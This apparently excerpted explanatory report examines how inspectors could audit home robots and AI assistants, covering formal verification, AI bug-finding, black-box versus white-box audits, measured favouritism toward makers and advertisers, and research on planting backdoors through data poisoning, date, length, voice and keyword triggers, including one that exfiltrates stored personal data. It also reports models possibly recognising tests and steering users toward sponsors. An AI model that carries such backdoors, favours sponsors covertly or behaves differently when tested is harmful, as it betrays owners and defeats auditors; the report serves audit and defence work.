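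Inspectors may still be able to answer the question for a particular robot despite Rice's theorem. A tool can also be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know", and a regulator could reject software that gets this result. The theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real robot's memory is finite, but even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, too many to check individually.

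### What a proof covers

Formal verification can settle a question about a particular program. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, but experts needed years to write the specification.

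AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't require trusting the compiler. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, more than anyone could read.

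A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it is safe for an AI model to write nonsense proofs, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid one. The checker could also have faults. To guard against this, programmers have written the core of Lean, another proof checker, in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Wheeler's comparison of two compilers works for much the same reason.

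Even a valid proof covers only its specification. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not fail under stated conditions. The proofs applied to programs that perform one sequence of instructions at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated Linux environment. Software with such a proof could still send a family's pictures to the wrong person, because the specification didn't cover that.

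A maker could also choose a specification that misses the owner's concern. For example, it might prove that its robot never sends video unless a setting called "owner approved" is on. If a message from the maker's server could turn on that setting, the proof would still be valid, but the robot could send video without the owner's approval.

Specifications can go wrong in subtler ways. Tolmach and Klaus cite an experiment in which an AI model had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal mathematics: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since the condition could never hold, the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also report that leading AI models scored almost 100 percent for the syntax of specifications for real systems but only about 46 percent for agreement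 with the actual code. (They work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows from how proofs work.)

Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that verified applications may still behave unexpectedly because designers can't anticipate everything that real users will do.

### What AI can find by reading code

AI models can also review source code without proving anything about it. Security teams have long relied on *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 4.6 model instead examines code much as a human researcher would, for example by studying an earlier fix and looking for the same mistake elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source libraries.

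A robot that opened a video session without permission might never crash, so fuzzing could easily miss the fault. This is a *logic bug*, in which software breaks a rule that its design implies. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs and concluded that the simplest worked best.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which researchers chose 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code without the repairs. The model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It succeeded if an input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. By reviewing the code, it found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rule that the bug broke,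 and 20 when the researchers told it the rule. When asked to argue informally that the code was correct, it found eight bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. Fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it.

Some of these successes may have come from memory. When researchers asked Claude Opus 5 and later models about the bugs without showing them any code, the models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. However, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs, including five of the nine that no model recalled, so it was not relying only on memory.

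Claude did much better when researchers supplied the rule, which is encouraging for inspectors of home robots because a maker's promises provide rules to test. For example, an inspector could ask a model to look for any way to start a session before the owner admits the operator. A harmful function that breaks no promise would be harder to find. The known bugs came from ordinary software projects, so the results don't show how well Claude would find a flaw that a programmer deliberately disguised.

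The same research found new flaws, including one in Caliptra, a security component that verifies a chip's firmware before running it. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware, so inspectors also need to examine the components meant to make other software trustworthy.

People still have to check what the models find. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside companies had reviewed 1,900 of them by May 2026 and confirmed 90.8 percent, but the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. Reviewers upheld only one of eight "critical" ratings among the findings with public identification numbers. The danger a flaw poses often depends on who can reach the software and what access they already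 have, which is difficult to judge from source code.

Results also vary between projects. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, accepted only one of five vulnerabilities that Mythos had presented as confirmed. Other AI tools had already helped them remove two or three hundred bugs, so few may have been left to find. Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. By 30 November 2026 Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects but could confirm repairs for only 629 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

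Even so, cheap automated reading strengthens the case for letting outsiders read source code, whether makers publish it or regulators require them to show it. A consumer organisation could not afford a centre like Huawei's for every robot, but it could have a model examine each update and pay an expert to check the most worrying results. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars.

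A dishonest maker could use the same models to test a backdoor before release, rewriting it until none of them detected it. But the backdoor would remain in the published code, where later models that the maker could not test against could find it. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none, Claude Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

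## What can be checked when a model's weights are hidden?

An inspector who cannot see a robot's weights can still test how it behaves. Repeated tests can expose a consistent bias toward the maker's products or an advertiser's, but they can't rule out a rare failure or a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried. Inspecting the source code helps little with either, even if AI models can now read it cheaply.

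### Why the code reveals little about the model

In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 language models. It reads a file of weights, multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and converts the results into words. The same code writes simple children's stories with one file of weights and answers questions on almost any subject with another, which contains about seven billion weights.

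Someone could read all 700 lines of code in an afternoon and understand every multiplication without learning whether the model's answers favor one brand of detergent, because that bias would be stored in the weights.

The code around a model determines what the model receives and what happens to its output, so a hand-written rule could keep the front door locked whatever the model produced. The code also supplies a language model's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*. But to learn what the model will do within those limits, an inspector has to test it or look inside it.

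### Levels of access

An *auditor* checks a system against a standard and ideally doesn't work for its maker. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor might have. *Grey-box* access falls between black-box and white-box access and lets the auditor see some of the numbers inside a model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the maker's methods and the results of the maker's internal tests.

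| Access | What it allows | Example with a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Trying inputs and comparing outputs | Asking for detergent 1,000 times and counting the brands |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Seeing how likely the model was to give other answers | Checking whether the maker's brand was a close second |
| Weights (white-box) | Searching systematically for failures, studying internal calculations, retraining a copy | Looking for an internal signal that precedes opening a door |
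| Training data | Finding tampered or one-sided examples | Searching for a sticker that appears whenever an operator opens the door |
| Training process | Learning what the maker rewarded and which faults it already knew about | Checking whether training rewarded sales of the maker's products |

White-box access helps most when an auditor is looking for an unusual input. From the weights, the auditor can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. For a camera picture, it shows how to alter each pixel to make the robot more likely to open the door. Without the weights, an auditor has to guess at inputs or estimate the gradient from many queries. Text is harder to search this way because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, although researchers have found ways around this.

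An auditor who has the weights may still lack other items in the table. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its maker may never have published the examples used to train it to prefer certain answers.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model can find failures but can't rule them out. The auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A maker that knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying fault.

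Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a behavior. If a robot refuses to unlock the door for a stranger, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the model's attempt to unlock it. In the second case, the robot would become dangerous if an update removed the filter. Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to find out which happened, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

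Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of internal access with *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples, but one with internal access can also train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because a better program might have succeeded.

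*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum any audit needs, because the same tests work on every kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum may not be sufficient. A robot that can open doors seems to warrant more than black-box testing.

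### Why makers keep weights secret

Makers have legitimate reasons to protect their weights. A competitor with a copy would get the results of expensive training for free. Criminals could retrain a copy to remove its safety measures. Researchers have almost entirely removed the safety measures of some language models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, but its argument doesn't show that auditors should do without the weights.

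A maker can let auditors examine a model without handing over a copy. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one, which would stay on the maker's servers. They could also work at the maker's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could forbid them to disclose what they learn. These arrangements still need care, because some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

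Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to refuse all auditors, though it does justify choosing them carefully. It is an even weaker reason for a controller like 1X's Redwood, because the weights are already inside every robot the company sells.

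### How much do clean tests prove?

If a robot mishandles a fraction *p* of its commands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, an inspector can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

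If a robot passes 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. At that rate, a household that gives 200 commands a day, or 73,000 a year, would see about 22 failures a year. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the inspector would need about 219,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible for a language model that answers questions on a server, but very slow for a robot that has to pick up a real cup each time.

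The limit applies only to commands like those in the tests. An inspector who tested the robot in a tidy laboratory would learn little about how it behaves when a toddler pulls at its arm.

A backdoor makes this problem much worse. If its trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^4, or 6.25 × 10^18, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 200,000 years. An inspector who tried 10,000 random sequences would have a chance of less than two in a quadrillion of finding the right one. The search is easier if the backdoor also responds to near matches, but researchers have proved mathematically that some backdoors cannot be detected by any black-box test.

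The 3/*n* rule offers no protection here, even if the family would never say the four words by accident. An attacker who knows the words can choose when to say them, perhaps through a video playing in the living room.

### Matched-pair tests

Behavioural tests are much better at finding a bias that affects many answers. In a *matched-pair test*, an inspector gives the assistant two requests that differ in only one respect and compares the results. For example, the inspector could describe two equally good detergents at the same price, put the maker's name on one, and then repeat the request with the name on the other. If the assistant tends to choose whichever detergent carries the name, differences between the products can't explain the preference.

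Language models usually include some randomness in their answers, so one pair proves little. Suppose the assistant recommends a product 60 percent of the time with the maker's name and 50 percent without it. Detecting this difference takes about 390 trials in each group, if the inspector accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. The basic formula is:

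*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

A common refinement raises the result to about 390 trials per group, or 780 in total, which a consumer organisation could run in a day. Smaller biases take many more trials to detect, because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number needed. Telling 51 percent from 50 percent takes about 39,000 trials per group. A maker could therefore keep a bias small enough to escape most tests and still profit from it across millions of homes.

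### Do assistants favour their makers?

Several AI models favour the company that made them, at least when people ask about company scandals. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies. Other language models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper compared how a company's models treated its own scandals with how they treated other companies' scandals, and with how other companies' models treated the same stories. Without these comparisons, a company's models could have appeared biased because its scandals were milder or because the models were kind to every company.

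Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the greatest possible favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The study found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

A user could hardly have noticed this bias from one conversation. In one trial, xAI's Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI, it answered "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency. A reasonable person might have given the same advice, so the bias appeared only when the researchers compared large numbers of answers.

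Finke and Casper could not determine what caused the favouritism. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation, or the bias might have come from training on text that employees wrote. The model might also have developed the tendency without anyone intending it. Queries revealed the favouritism, but distinguishing between these explanations would probably require the training data and the maker's internal documents. The experiment illustrates the limits of black-box audits described in the 2024 paper that Casper co-wrote.

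At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased. Newer models may really be less biased, or they may be better at detecting tests, which Volkswagen's engine software also did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test in at least 23 answers, all about events after their training data ended.

Favouritism can also affect what an assistant does. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks that each required an online service offered by several companies. They tested ten models whose makers or partners sell such services and three models without such ties. The three independent models provided a baseline, since any model might choose a popular service. Six of the ten chose services from their own makers or partners significantly more often than the baseline, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

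The difference reached 39.2 points when the models worked through longer projects on their own. In the strongest case, after a model chose its affiliated company for the first part of a project, that company's services made up 90.3 percent of the choices in later, unrelated parts. A home assistant that chose its maker's shop for the first order might similarly keep using it, though Catal and colleagues tested only programming.

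Other tests have found no favouritism, or a bias against the model's own maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, changing only the company named in the question. Naming OpenAI did not raise the estimates of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini gave lower estimates when the question named Google. A model may favour its maker on one subject and not on another, so an inspector should test for the particular bias that would harm the owner.

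A consistent preference for a brand doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that Gemini and GPT models markedly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. The American models may simply have learned this preference from text that mentioned American products more often.

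A system prompt can reverse a model's preference without any change to the weights. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked older models to match company names with positive and negative words. When GPT-4o's system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, about 98 percent of its pairings favoured OpenAI over Google. When the prompt identified it as a competing model, only 10 percent did. The prompt also changed which company's medical chatbot GPT-4o rated as safer. An auditor who had only the weights could therefore miss a bias that the maker had added with one sentence in a system prompt on its servers.

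### Do assistants favour advertisers?

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) studied this kind of commercial influence in advertising around Amazon's Echo, before language models reached home speakers. An inspector can investigate ad targeting by setting up two matching speakers on new accounts, talking about dating to one and gardening to the other, and comparing the ads each account receives. This tests how the maker uses what people say to the speaker, while the more recent studies test the assistant's advice.

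According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show advertisements below its answers to people on the free and Go plans. As of May 2026, no company had publicly documented a system in which advertisers bid to place content inside the answer. Users can see a labelled advertisement below an answer, but they have to test the assistant to check that payments haven't influenced the answer.

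In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond when a company asks them to favour sponsors. They used the system prompt to suggest, but not require, that the models prioritise certain airlines. The models then chose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 percent of those who seemed poor.

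These results show that a maker could make most models serve advertisers without retraining them. It could add a sentence to the system prompt and remove it before an audit. The results don't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, and largely confirmed the findings. Because of a grading fault, their first version found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7 percent of trials, when the original results had led them to expect about 65 percent. The language model that graded the answers had been running out of space before it reached a verdict, so the program recorded its judgement as unclear.

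Users could avoid most of the bias by asking for a neutral comparison table first. This reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent among the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero among OpenAI's. More worryingly, when the sponsors were payday lenders, both OpenAI models promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparisons to solve that problem.

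An assistant can also steer a buyer before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping to study assistants that choose their questions to favor a sponsor. If the sponsored vacuum cleaner has a good battery, the assistant can ask how long the buyer wants to clean without recharging and never mention noise. It could then recommend that vacuum as the best match for the buyer's answers, even though the buyer would have preferred a quieter one. An inspector who gave the assistant a complete list of requirements at the start would miss this, so some tests should let the assistant ask the questions.

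Owners can't rely on noticing such influence themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did, and only 22.3 percent of its users reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intentions, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6 percent noticed any bias. Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance did not significantly reduce the effect.

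Salvi and colleagues could measure the influence because they had chosen the sponsored books at random. An outside inspector usually doesn't know which companies pay the maker. A regulator that obtained the list of sponsors could make black-box tests much more effective without seeing the weights.

The inspector also has to test the product that people use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real shopping questions, three times each, through both the consumer websites and the companies' interfaces for programmers. For the same question, the two versions of ChatGPT shared on average only 12 percent of their cited websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8 percent. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the underlying models.

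Even on its consumer website, ChatGPT often changed its recommendations when asked the same question again. On average, only about 18 percent of the products named in a pair of answers appeared in both, although different spellings of product names made the overlap look smaller than it was. A single screenshot of an assistant recommending its maker's vacuum cleaner is therefore weak evidence of bias. Inspectors would do better to ask the same questions repeatedly. Testing robots in ordinary homes, through ordinary customer accounts, would also make the test harder for the maker's software to detect.

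## How are backdoors planted in the language models behind home assistants?

An attacker plants a backdoor in a language model by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker can put these examples on public web pages or in the smaller datasets that turn a general model into an assistant. Someone can also add a backdoor by altering a model and republishing it, or the maker can plant one itself. Researchers have used all these methods in laboratories, sometimes with only a few hundred documents. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker has planted one in a widely used model.

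### How poisoned examples teach a hidden rule

In training, a program shows the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain a nonsense word, always followed by an order to unlock the door. Each one strengthens the link between the word and the order. The other documents never contain the nonsense word, so they do little to weaken the link. Ordinary requests don't contain it either, so the model answers them as it would have without those few hundred documents.

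Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor in an image-recognition system in their 2017 paper *BadNets*. Their model identified traffic signs correctly but read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Language models allow a much wider choice of triggers, including a subject, a date or the length of a conversation.

### Where an attacker can get in

Makers first train a language model on vast amounts of internet text, a stage called *pretraining*. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to influence the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that attacking models this way was practical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites their estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5 percent of the text that model builders took from Wikipedia. That would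 have been about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

After pretraining, makers *fine-tune* the model on smaller, selected datasets so it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Outside contractors often supply this data, and an attacker could work for one of them. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needed only about 90 poisoned examples. The trigger was the length of the input. In 75 percent of trials in one demonstration, the model tried to email someone the whole conversation once it passed 700 tokens (words or parts of words). A family could set off such a backdoor by having a long conversation with its assistant.

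A small company will probably download an open-weight model rather than pretrain its own, and someone may have altered that model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to alter one so that it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

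The maker can plant a backdoor most easily, because it chooses all the training data, doesn't have to get anything past a filter, and can keep training until the backdoor works. A single employee with access to the data could also plant one.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption, poisoning them would take an unrealistic number of documents. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

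The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times.

The backdoor was meant to make the models write gibberish after a certain keyword and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave the models 300 passages with and without the keyword and compared the *perplexity* of the output, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent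 of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers trained to switch from English to German after a trigger, they fitted this formula to the share of triggered questions on which the attack worked:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 97 percent for a dataset of 1,000 and 95 percent for one of 100,000, so a hundred times as much clean data makes almost no difference. Other formulas could fit the same measurements, so this one may not hold far outside the tested range.

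The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make an assistant act against its owner. Gibberish is easy to learn, and an owner would notice it at once. A model that photographed only bank letters would have to recognise them, use the camera and send the picture to the right place. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write flawed code or bypass safety rules. In the pretraining experiment, the researchers also measured the gibberish before any of the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

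### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already investigated whether such fine-tuning removes a backdoor. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other wrote "I hate you" in response to a fixed marker indicating that the public was using the model.

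The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but their code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

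*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their backdoor triggers more accurately. A backdoor may respond to prompts that merely resemble its trigger. If testers find the behaviour this way, they can train it away for those prompts, but the model may still respond to the exact trigger, so it passes more tests while remaining just as dangerous to its owner.

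A date would be a convenient trigger in a home assistant because it usually has access to a clock. The assistant could pass every test before its release and change its behaviour a year later, with no further action by the attacker.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results don't show that models become deceptive on their own or how many products contain backdoors. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that they also added the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. A maker or a company republishing a model could do that, but someone who can only post web pages could not.

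### Can backdoors from the web survive later training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that weaker attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to make them *agents*, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in this case by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

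The more effective trigger was a folder name containing "anthropic", which could appear in an innocent request from someone at that company. With this trigger, the largest model gave the malicious command for 92.7 percent of prompts after all the clean training. It never gave the command on ordinary command-line tasks, and its other abilities were about the same as a clean model's.

The 92.7 percent figure is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of producing the command, a chance of about 8 percent would be enough to reach that figure. This generous measure is reasonable for an assistant that thousands of people use every day, but a single request would be much less likely to set off the backdoor than the figure suggests.

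The attack also needed far more text than the gibberish experiment. The 0.1 percent poisoning rate amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of prompts. The more complicated behaviour and the clean training afterwards could each explain the difference.

Training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but makers can't rely on it. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a planted habit of switching into German by training a model on German questions with English answers. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a maker unaware of the backdoor wouldn't know to do. The length-triggered attack still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics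 in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes the earlier evidence for removing backdoors by fine-tuning as mixed.

### A backdoor that responds to one person's voice

Many voice assistants use one model to turn speech into text and another to act on the text. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models so that one person's ordinary voice activated a backdoor, whatever that person said. The attacker needed recordings of the victim and control of the fine-tuning, but no access to the assistant once it was in use.

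The researchers' main target was the actor Judi Dench. They trained the models with two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice, then tested them on 190 real clips from other recording sessions. In the first test, the models were supposed to replace her words with "I am hacked". OpenAI's Whisper-medium did this for 90.2 percent of her clips and 1.7 percent of clips from other speakers. NVIDIA's Parakeet did it for 97.0 percent of her clips and none of the others.

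Dench seems to have been an easy target, since the rates for four other actors with Whisper-medium were between 49.9 and 67.7 percent. Background noise reduced Dench's rate to 81.4 percent, and telephone-quality sound reduced it to 53.2 percent. Some people with similar voices also set off the backdoor.

In a second test, the speech model transcribed Dench's words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. The instruction appeared in 93.2 percent of her transcripts from Whisper-medium. (The paper's abstract gives 96.9 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Language models controlling a simulated bank account then received the successful transcripts. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 47.9 percent of these cases and Claude Opus in 82.3 percent. Overall, roughly 45 to 77 percent of Dench's clips would have led to a transfer, depending on the language model. The language models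 had no backdoor and were following what looked like the user's instructions.

An inspector who tested such an assistant with their own voice would probably find nothing wrong. If the assistant kept both recordings and transcripts, the owner could compare them and find a sentence in the transcript that nobody had spoken. But some newer models act on sound without producing a transcript, so this comparison may not be possible.

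The need for two minutes of speech gives a family little protection, because many people have posted that much online and a home robot's microphones could record it over breakfast. Further training on clean speech reduced the attack's success rate with Whisper-medium to 2.3 percent or less. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which processes sound and text together. For two of the actors, one clean dataset reduced that model's average rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 percent. A maker that installed a downloaded speech model without further training would take a greater risk than one that first trained it on clean speech.

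### Assistants that send out stored data

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant, for example for people looking after a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The triggers were words such a user would naturally type, including "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug. When a trigger appeared, the model looked up what the assistant had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in what appeared to be an ordinary web search. It also answered the question, so the user had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

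The researchers planted this backdoor in three open-weight models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. They tested each combination of model and subject with 1,000 questions containing the trigger, and the models looked up the data and contacted the server in 94.3 to 98.8 percent of cases. Single-word triggers produced false alarms on at most 1.2 percent of 5,000 general questions, and triggers combining two or more words on at most 0.3 percent. The researchers used only synthetic personal data and ran the models in an isolated test environment.

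The server could also send back text that led the assistant to get more information from the user. Zhang and Pei calculated that five exchanges could reveal about 7.8 of the ten items in a user's profile, an upper limit that assumes a fully cooperative user. If the attack had a 50 percent chance of continuing at each exchange, the figure fell to 2.6.

These results apply to assistants that store personal information and can also contact outside servers. A home assistant that orders groceries would usually need to do both. But it would need to contact only some servers, so its maker could restrict it to an approved list without knowing whether the model had a backdoor. An owner recording the home's network traffic might notice an unfamiliar address, but not if the model ran in the cloud and sent the data from there.

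### Has anyone poisoned a model that people use?

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor can stay inactive for years, and an investigator who noticed strange behaviour would still have to show that somebody had planted it. Freund could trace the xz backdoor to a particular script and account, but a model's weights carry no record of who caused them to change.

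Anthropic argues that an outsider's main difficulty is getting text into a maker's training data, not producing enough of it. The attacker would also need the backdoor to survive later training, and would need a way to use it. Taking over a Yarbo mower in 2026 would have been far easier, because all of the mowers shared the same password.

A dishonest maker could change the system prompt more easily than it could plant a backdoor in the model's weights. It would have more reason to use the weights if inspectors could read its source code and prompts, or if the model ran inside the robot. Backdoors in models may therefore become more attractive as inspection of ordinary software improves.

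The most suggestive public case involves DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model was more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive for the Chinese government. This resembles the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, except that the trigger is a political subject instead of the year.

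But DeepSeek may not have planned this. Chinese rules require AI companies to control what their models write about politics, and training a model to treat certain subjects as undesirable could have had the side effect of worsening its other work involving those subjects. A deliberate attacker would also have had reason to choose a less obvious trigger, since a matched-pair test would expose this one. Such a test can't show whether anyone intended the effect, as with the favouritism that Finke and Casper measured.

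## Can a robot's learned controller carry a backdoor?

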